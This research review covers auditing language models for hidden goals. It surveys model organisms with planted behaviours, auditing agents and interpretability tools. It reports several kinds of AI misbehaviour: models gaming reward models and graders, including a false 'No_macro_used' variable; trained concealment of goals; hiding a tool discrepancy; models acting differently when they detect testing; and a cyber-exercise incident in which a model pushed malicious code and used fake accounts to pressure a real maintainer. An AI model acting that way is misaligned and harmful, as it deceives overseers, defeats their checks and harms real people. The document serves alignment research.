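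The process that selects characters might also have something like a goal of its own. Marks and colleagues imagine that developers train a model to hold users' attention, and it learns to switch characters until one succeeds. The whole system could then pursue attention even if no character wanted it. Deception could arise in the same way. A model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics might switch, whenever the subject came up, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. That character would honestly say that it didn't know, and a lie detector that tracked the character's beliefs would not detect a lie. To detect the deception, researchers would have to notice that the model changes character only when someone asks about the Olympics.

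## Testing the methods on planted goals and in real investigations

If a language model acquires a goal by accident during training, nobody has a record of it. An investigator may report that the model wants approval, but no one can check whether the report is right. Researchers therefore test their methods on *model organisms*, models that they deliberately train to have a known hidden goal or quirk. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the trainers planted try to find it.

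### A model that exploits its grader

Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and a model can score well by exploiting them without giving better answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model the goal of exploiting such mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused the game and describe a version built from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

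The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases when it answered users, and to hide that it was doing so.

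The five remaining biases help to show whether the model has a goal or only 47 habits. A model that does whatever it believes will score highly would have a reason to act on a bias it had only read about, which a model with only habits would lack. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported that their model extended its behaviour to biases that training had never rewarded. This model organism therefore fits the functional definition of a goal better than most, because its actions depend on what it believes about reward models.

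Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three of them found its hidden objective, as *AuditBench* recounts (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompting tricks such as having the model write the user's side of a conversation. It is hard to tell how much the interpretability tools helped, because anyone who searched the data could find documents that described the biases outright. Four teams is also a small sample, and no one who has learned the answer can repeat the test.

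### Automated auditors

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game as many times as they like, and it starts fresh each time. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* described an investigator agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. Running many investigators in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these figures may somewhat overstate its ability.

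Interpretability tools and data search were both important for winning, but they overlapped. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the organism's own data and failed with one trained on data that lacked the Oxford documents, so the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. That would be of little use in a real audit, where there is probably no document describing the goal.

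Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, on generic data alone. Their auditing agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models, not just list the behaviours.

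Agents with the NLA could win without access to training data, a result the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the game. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, read the NLA's explanations across the response and found the chocolate described as a known reward-model bias.

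The NLA helped agents connect a bias they had already seen to the reason behind it, though it didn't help them find noticeably more biases. That connection separates a goal from a habit. Agents could also make it by searching the training data, if they looked in the right place. Those with access only to the early training documents tended to search for "reward model" and find the Oxford paper almost at once, and for them the NLA was close to a distraction. Agents that also had the later training data did worse because they assumed the problem had started in later training and mostly looked there.

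The NLA started as a copy of the organism, so it had learned from the Oxford documents before its own training began. It might have received an activation about a chocolate recipe and added "known reward-model bias" from memory. The effect of the layer is some evidence against this, because the layer should have mattered less if the phrase came purely from the NLA's memory. The output of an NLA trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which fits earlier work that found features for reward-model bias only around the middle. Either way, the auditor learned something true about what the model had stored, but a phrase added from the NLA's memory would not show that the model was using this knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

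### Fifty-six organisms and thirteen sets of tools

Results from a single organism may depend on its peculiarities. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One organism responds to impossible programming problems with fake solutions written to pass the given tests. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

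Half of the organisms learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown that behaviour, and half learned it from example conversations. At first, many of them confessed when asked. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one, which explicitly penalised confessions, for the rest.

An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each organism 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous standard. Black-box tools used only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or changed its activations.

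| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in varied batches | 58.0% |
| Prompts on which the model writes the user's next message, in varied batches | 53.2% |
| Openings of answers for the model to finish, in varied batches | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
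| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second language model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

White-box tools helped on the easiest organisms, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. The average success rate on these was 46.9% over five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on organisms that had learned from conversations, and they lowered the success rate by three to four points on organisms with the stricter training. Across all tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

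These averages include some successes. One organism expressed scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8, because features about AI governance led the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15.

Some of the trouble came from the investigator. For the organism that faked solutions, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for fake solutions. Honesty steering often made organisms admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed those false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool reveals and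 what an investigator does with it. They expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a weak investigator by the standards of late 2026, so the white-box scores could well rise without any change in the tools.

Black-box methods have limits too. In an earlier game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators with only black-box access could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming on tests of ability.

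### When the model's explanation is missing or false

When an investigator with a white-box tool discovers that a model favours red cars, the tool may have revealed this, or the investigator could have learned it just as easily by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed *Pando* to separate these possibilities by controlling what models reveal about themselves.

The experiment used 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model, trained to answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a certain car. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each copy decided by a hidden rule that used one to four of them. A third of the copies learned to explain their true rule, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to give a false rule that used entirely different fields. An investigating program saw ten inputs with a copy's decisions, and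 sometimes the output of one tool. It then inferred a rule and used it to predict the copy's other decisions.

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can add:

$$\text{Acc}^{*}(D, V, W) - \text{Acc}^{*}(D, V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

$\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the evidence in brackets, where $D$ is the set of example decisions, $V$ is the model's explanation and $W$ is the tool's output. $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds to $D$ and $V$ about the model's decision $Y$ on a new input $X$. If the tool adds 0.02 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can raise accuracy by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or ten percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, $I$ is zero and the tool can't raise accuracy.

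The table shows how many new decisions the investigators predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two points.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
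| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| None, but with a search over possible rules | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. Otherwise, only gradient-based white-box tools helped. These estimate how much a slight change to a field would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Relevance patching refines this approach. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

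The last row shows the results of a simple program that lists rules consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among them. Without using the model's internals, it almost matched relevance patching on the models that gave false explanations. But the program was given the form of the rule, which no auditor of a natural goal would know. Relevance patching was also better at identifying which fields mattered, and its advantage was clearer when there were few examples. With only three, it beat the examples alone by about ten points.

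Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed by scoring how strongly each tool's output pointed to each field and analysing what explained the variation in scores. For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field explained 56% of the variation, and which field it was explained 3%. For the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional next word from its middle layers, those figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens therefore mostly showed what the model was reading, while relevance patching showed what its decision depended on. Because a belief or goal has to guide behaviour, a tool that shows only what the model is reading will often mislead an overseer.

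The result should not count too heavily against circuit tracing or sparse autoencoders in general. The model was tiny, and the feature dictionaries came from the model before the researchers trained the rules into it, so the dictionaries may have lacked features for those rules. A rule for buying cars is also much simpler than a goal.

### From planted goals to natural ones

Most of the differences between planted and natural goals suggest that natural ones will be harder to find. Planted goals are narrow, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A goal that developed over the whole of training might be spread much more widely. Planted goals are also added late, so researchers can compare the model before and after. An earlier study found that an agent comparing activations before and after narrow training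 could identify the subject of that training much better than prompting could. Researchers can't make such a clean comparison for a goal that developed gradually.

Many planted goals are also described in text. This made a large difference in AuditBench, where the best black-box tool, which has the model continue raw text, found 86.6% of the behaviours in organisms that had learned from documents and had the milder training. The tool had a modest advantage over chat on organisms that had learned from conversations, and that advantage largely disappeared when those organisms had also had the stricter training. Some natural goals may be described in text too, such as one that a model picks up from stories about scheming AI, but most will not be.

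In other respects the games may be harder than real audits. Trainers taught these organisms not to confess, but a model that develops a goal naturally may not try to hide it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this easier case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person and an automated agent examined five models using Anthropic's production methods. They identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company without concealing it, and they didn't flag the two benign ones. Including benign models is important because auditors also need to avoid false alarms. Investigators using AuditBench know that there is a planted behaviour to find, but in a real audit there may be nothing to find.

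Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails on planted rules will probably fail in real audits, because those are harder. That is a sensible default, but a sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text can miss the Oxford biases because ordinary text doesn't mention them. It might do better with a goal that the model had formed from ordinary text. A tool that succeeds on organisms made in several different ways deserves more trust than one that scores well on only one kind, but neither result shows how often the tool would find a natural goal.

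### Investigations without an answer key

In real investigations, researchers must check one method with another. This works best when the second method independently finds a cause of the behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English message in another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker, even before the word "vodka" appeared. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", and the model still replied in Russian. They then found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. A model trained on these examples would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language, as the explanations suggested.

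Another case from the audit of Opus 4.6 was less conclusive. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its instructions said the user couldn't see the tool's output, but also that it should report results accurately.

According to the NLA's explanations, Opus had computed 491 before it called the tool and then returned to its own answer. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence an output, supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's answer. The two methods work very differently, so their agreement is good evidence about where the number came from.

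It is weaker evidence about why Opus reported 491. Opus may have judged that the tool was wrong and given the answer it believed. It may have wanted the user to think that the tool had returned 491. Or it may have given its own answer without judging the tool at all. The explanations did mention deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the model was registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. That is plausible, but the same NLA failed to mention the model's suspicions of a test right beside the words that expressed them, so the lack of an earlier mention is only weak evidence against a plan to deceive. Researchers could repeat the task and tell Opus that the user can see the tool's output. If Opus mentioned the conflict only when told this, concealment would be a more likely explanation.

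### A false statement and an unseen grader

Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, produced a more worrying case during training. It was told to complete a task without macros (named shortcuts that expand into longer code), but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" near the top of its script.

We can tell that the statement was false without interpretability, but whom it was meant for is an open question. Although the model's written output never mentioned a grader, the NLA's explanations described reasoning about one and described the variable as a trick to mislead it. If the explanations are correct, the model believed a grader would check its work and had a goal of getting past the check.

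Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with the experiment on a different model, Opus 4.6, which gave even numbers for a reward it never mentioned. That experiment doesn't show what Mythos Preview was doing in this transcript. It may have written the variable as a note about the instructions, much as a careless programmer leaves a comment that is no longer true. The NLA may also have confabulated, since "a trick to fool the grader" is the sort of explanation a language model might invent for a false statement.

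Changing the model's beliefs about its audience could help show whether it made the false statement to mislead a grader or out of careless habit. Developers could give it the same task with instructions saying either that nobody will grade the script or that the grader will run the code and ignore its variables. The false statement should become much rarer in both versions if the model made it to mislead a grader, and should appear about as often as before if it was a careless habit.

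### Whether Claude Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI ran such tests with some safety filters disabled and access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

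Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas" in the exercise. Either it believed this and the attack was a terrible error of judgement, or it was willing to harm people to complete a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also describes four earlier incidents in which Claude held this kind of belief because its instructions had wrongly told it that it was in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5, however, reached its conclusion by its own reasoning.

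Anthropic published its assessment of the July incident on 23 October, and AISI's researchers published a separate investigation the same day. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) read the model's full chain of thought and replayed the incident with altered evidence. They summarized the transcript up to just before the attack, as long-running agents routinely do with their own work, and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person. They let the model continue from there in a simulator with no internet connection. In separate runs, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone and whether the exercise's rules allowed it.

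Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

A simple model of the decision shows what needs explaining. Suppose the agent attacks if

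$$B > qC$$

where $B$ is how much it values completing the task this way, $q$ is its credence that the maintainer is real, and $C$ is how much it minds harming a real person. The added facts raised the credence it expressed when asked, but its behaviour didn't change. Either $B$ was greater than $C$, so that it would attack even if it were certain, or the credence that guided its actions was not the one it reported. The first would be a fact about its goals and the second about its beliefs, and they call for different remedies.

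Järviniemi and colleagues favour a hypothesis that involves both, which they call motivated reasoning. On this hypothesis, the model's commitment to its approach led it to conclude wrongly that the approach was acceptable. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave clearly invalid arguments more often than any other model they tested. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

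This one-sidedness is some evidence of motivated reasoning, but some of it would occur without any motive, because the maintainer was real and arguments to the contrary were likely to be worse. A stronger test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could complete only if a certain person was real. If its bad arguments then favoured the conclusion that the person was real, that would be much more convincing evidence of motivated reasoning.

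In many runs the model may have had no active belief on the matter. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the transcripts with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depends partly on the question. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would cause real harm. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

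A further difficulty is that the replays really were simulations. A model that suspected this could attack without believing it was harming anyone, and still answer the direct question as the story seemed to require. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often recognised the simulation. Reading the other models' chains of thought can't rule out that they suspected it too, since they may not have written it down.

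Opus 5.5, a newer model, produced no attacks in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test. Researchers with access to the activations could suppress Opus 5.5's representations of being tested, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario. If Opus 5.5 then began to attack, its restraint in the replays would be weak evidence of how it would treat a maintainer it believed to be real.

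## Accounting for the whole network and ruling a goal out

An investigator can show that a language model has a harmful goal with good evidence of that one goal, but ruling out harmful goals requires evidence about every part of the network and every situation the model might meet. Auditing games mostly test whether investigators can find a goal, while a developer about to release a model cares more about ruling harmful goals out. The developer can test the model's behaviour many times, or try to explain so much of the network that few parts could contain an undiscovered goal.

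### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent 3,000 independent tasks and it never sabotages one. If the agent sabotages a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance of a clean record over $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

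For 3,000 tasks the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one set of tests in twenty would show no sabotage. But a rate just below 0.1% is consistent with the result, and would mean about a million acts of sabotage over a billion requests. The bound is weaker if the grader misses some sabotage or the tests repeat a few scenarios.

| Evidence | 95% upper bound | Cases this allows in a billion requests |
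|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean independent trials | 0.1% | 1 million |
| The same, with a grader that misses half of all sabotage | 0.2% | 2 million |
| 100 clean trials in each of 30 scenarios, if the scenario alone decides what the agent does | about 10% | about 100 million |
| 3 billion clean independent trials | 0.0000001% | 1 |

Every row assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the agent commits sabotage only when it sees a kind of password that exists only on live systems, and one in 10,000 real requests contains one. The developer could run tests for years without seeing any sabotage, and a billion real requests would still produce 100,000 cases.

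A model that recognises tests creates the same problem without any special trigger. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from the idea that it was being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Running more tests of the original kind, however many, would not have revealed this.

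A search of the model's internals also needs discounting. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a harmful goal, and let $s$ be the chance that the search finds such a goal if there is one. If the search never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the prior probability of a harmful goal, $\pi$, is 10%. Sheshadri and colleagues' automated investigator found the planted behaviour in 22.2% of runs on their hardest group of models. At that detection rate, one run that found nothing would lower the probability of a harmful goal only to 8%. If the detection rate, $s$, were 0.9, the probability would fall to about 1%. Nobody knows $s$ for goals that arise naturally, but it should be higher for a method that accounts for more of the network.

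### Sparse autoencoders and their remainder

Sparse autoencoders have been the field's main attempt at wide coverage, and they work on very large models. In 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic has since used them on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A sparse autoencoder never reproduces an activation exactly. When OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from 16 million features, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features had evidently left out information that GPT-4 uses to predict text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the reconstruction error remains significant and "shows no signs of going away".

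Some concepts have no feature at all. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million. As a rule of thumb, they suggested that finding a feature for a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens requires a dictionary with about a billion working features, some thirty times the size of theirs. A goal that becomes active this rarely would probably have no feature of its own.

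Barez and colleagues list further failures, such as features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. The most troublesome one for ruling out a goal is probably *feature absorption*. A feature that seems to stand for a general property can fail to activate on particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might be inactive on "short" if the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. A feature labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, so an investigator who saw it stay inactive through a whole conversation couldn't be sure that the model hadn't deceived anyone.

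Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expected classifiers built from a few autoencoder features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. The features also did poorly at *unlearning* (removing chosen knowledge from a model), and were no better than ordinary steering at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are good at turning up things nobody was looking for. That makes them useful for finding a goal, but gives little support for a claim that no goals remain undiscovered.

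### Why explaining 99% of the variance isn't enough

Even a small remainder can contain an important goal. The fraction of variance explained is an average over many tokens, and it weights each part of an activation by its size, so a goal barely affects it if the goal's representation is small, appears on few tokens, or both.

Scale a model's activations so that their total variance is 1. Suppose a goal adds a component of squared size $c^2$ along one direction on a fraction $f$ of tokens, and nothing on the rest. Its share of the variance is

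$$f(1-f)\,c^2 \approx f c^2$$

With $c^2 = 0.04$ and $f$ equal to one token in 10,000, the goal's share of the variance is 0.000004. An autoencoder that explains 99% of the variance leaves 0.01 unexplained, which is 2,500 times as much. It could miss this goal completely and its score would hardly change, so training does little to make it learn a feature for the goal.

The component can still determine what the model does. When it is active, its length is 0.2, since $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If later layers multiply it by 50, it adds 10 to the score of a harmful action relative to a harmless one, which multiplies the odds of the harmful action by about 22,000. A small component had large effects in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance, but the model could hardly complete unspoken steps of reasoning without it.

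Measuring the effect on the model's predictions is of limited help, because that effect is also averaged over tokens. If an explanation adds 10 nats to the prediction error on one token in 10,000, the average error rises by only 0.001 nats. Researchers could measure the fit on just the tokens where the model does something harmful, but they would have to find those tokens first.

### Decomposing the weights

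A dictionary trained on activations can learn only from what its training text makes active, but a dormant goal is already stored in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, to take the weights apart instead. They write the network's weights as a sum of components,

$$W = \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_c$$

and train the components to satisfy several demands together. They must add up to the original weights. The network must need as few of them as possible on any one input. And each should be as simple as possible.

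The follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), makes every component a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction and writes to one other. A small network predicts how much each component matters on the current input. During training, the method scales components down by random amounts, and it can scale those with low predicted importance almost to zero. If this changes the output, the prediction was wrong and training corrects it.

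This approach could help rule out goals because it leaves nothing out at the start. If researchers ran a model on millions of inputs and found components that no input needed, they would know that the network contains machinery they haven't seen at work, and where it is. They can't learn this from an autoencoder. Many of these components might be harmless leftovers from training, and researchers would still have to work out what each one does, but knowing which components to examine would be a much better starting point than having an unexplained remainder spread over every activation.

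So far the method has worked on very small networks. The two papers used toy models whose mechanisms the researchers knew in advance, so they could check the results. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Riggs (2025) extended the method to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and located components for concepts such as golf and basketball. The leading models of 2026 are thousands of times larger, and locating components for some concepts falls far short of accounting for every component.

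### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train a network to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which researchers can trace by hand.

One task was to close quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The sparse model does this almost as a programmer would. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another registers which kind they are. An attention head then uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text.

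*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares this with a 2022 circuit that GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something. That circuit contained over two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out any explanation of the MLPs. The sparse models handle behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a researcher can often understand a circuit fully in a day. The comparison is a little unfair, as Gao acknowledges, because GPT-2 was an existing model, while the sparse models were trained to be easy to explain.

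Sparse training takes a lot of computing power. The researchers estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear. Nanda's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use. In the nearer term, Gao hopes for an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build the next interpretable model. Gao also suggests linking a sparse model to part of an existing model to explain a narrow slice of the existing model's behaviour.

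Researchers do not yet understand even the sparse models as wholes. Gao notes that neurons and connections chosen at random from the whole model are much less interpretable than those in the circuits the team isolated. These circuits show what happens in tasks that the researchers chose. Ruling out a hidden goal would have to start with the neurons outside them.

### Swapping the network for its explanation

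If an explanation of a network is correct and complete, replacing the network with the explanation should produce the same behaviour. Gao describes two tests based on this idea.

The first applies to features. A researcher writes down when a feature is active, for example "on dates in legal documents". A second model reads only this description and a text, and estimates how active the feature should be on each token. The researcher replaces the real activations with these estimates and checks how much the network's performance suffers.

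The second, *causal scrubbing*, applies to circuits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in 2022. For example, researchers might hypothesise that one group of features in the circuit about Dallas represents only the state of Texas. They should then be able to replace its activations with ones from a prompt about Houston, and the model should still answer "Austin". For any part of the network that is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they should be able to use activations from a completely different prompt. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements at once. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

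According to Gao, the strongest versions of these tests so far give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers use weaker ones. Redwood's first demonstrations used tiny models, such as one that checks whether brackets balance. For the sparse models, Gao's team set everything outside the circuit to its average value over all the training data, which is stricter than averaging over examples of one task but weaker than full causal scrubbing. Gao isn't discouraged by the zeros, because they mean the field has a clear measure of progress and a lot of room to improve.

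But even a perfect score wouldn't solve the sampling problem, because researchers run a replacement test on a finite set of prompts. If the explanation and the network agree on all 3,000 prompts tested, the 95% upper bound on how often they disagree is again 0.1%, and again only for prompts like those. An explanation that left out the agent's reaction to live passwords would pass every test that didn't include a live password.

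A developer could avoid this problem by releasing the explanation in place of the network. A goal that the explanation had missed could then do no harm, because nothing would be running it. With the tools used on GPT-4, this would have reduced performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, which no company is likely to accept. Releasing the explanation also wouldn't remove a goal that its features capture but nobody has recognised.

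### Proofs and estimates

A proof could cover every input without running the model on each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then used their understanding of how the models did this to prove a minimum accuracy.

It is also possible to check every input to a toy network like this. There are $64^4$, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers when each number can take 64 values. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5000}$ possible inputs, so any proof about it has to use some understanding of how it works. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, on networks trained from 151 random starts. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a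 more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation of a network can be more than plausible.

They also found the main obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. Real networks follow their mechanism only approximately, and each step adds some noise with no pattern. Suppose a computation has 20 steps, each with an error of up to 0.1, and the answer is right as long as the total error stays below 1. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically no more than about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$. A proof can't assume that they cancel. It has to cover the case where all the errors point the same way and add up to 2, so it can't guarantee an answer that the network nearly always gets right.

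The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has responded by aiming for estimates instead of proofs. Its approach treats the errors as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. The resulting estimate can be wrong, but in principle this approach could estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested early methods for estimating how often a model would output a particular very unlikely token, using transformers with up to four layers. Methods that modelled the distribution of the network's internal values did better than plain sampling. *Importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for that search, did better still.

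This kind of estimate requires exact definitions of the bad output and of the inputs the model will receive. A developer can define "outputs this token" exactly, but not "pursues a harmful goal". The methods are also far from working on models as large as today's language models. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of models that nobody had yet interpreted, even though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters.

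### Cammarata's claim that neurons are already legible

Nearly all of this effort assumes that a network's own neurons are the wrong units. The standard explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons makes unrelated concepts share neurons. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers in the field had misread their own evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped produce some of that evidence at OpenAI.

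The best-known example was a neuron in an early image-recognition network, InceptionV1, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both have. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

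Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures in language models to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated functions. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, but calls all of this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

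In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with measurements on another Qwen model, which has 35 billion parameters. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of what individual neurons do. A judge given a description was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages on which the neuron fired from random text. When a neuron was removed, activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage that any repair of this kind could undo. This is a version of Gao's first test on a fairly large model, though for one neuron at a time.

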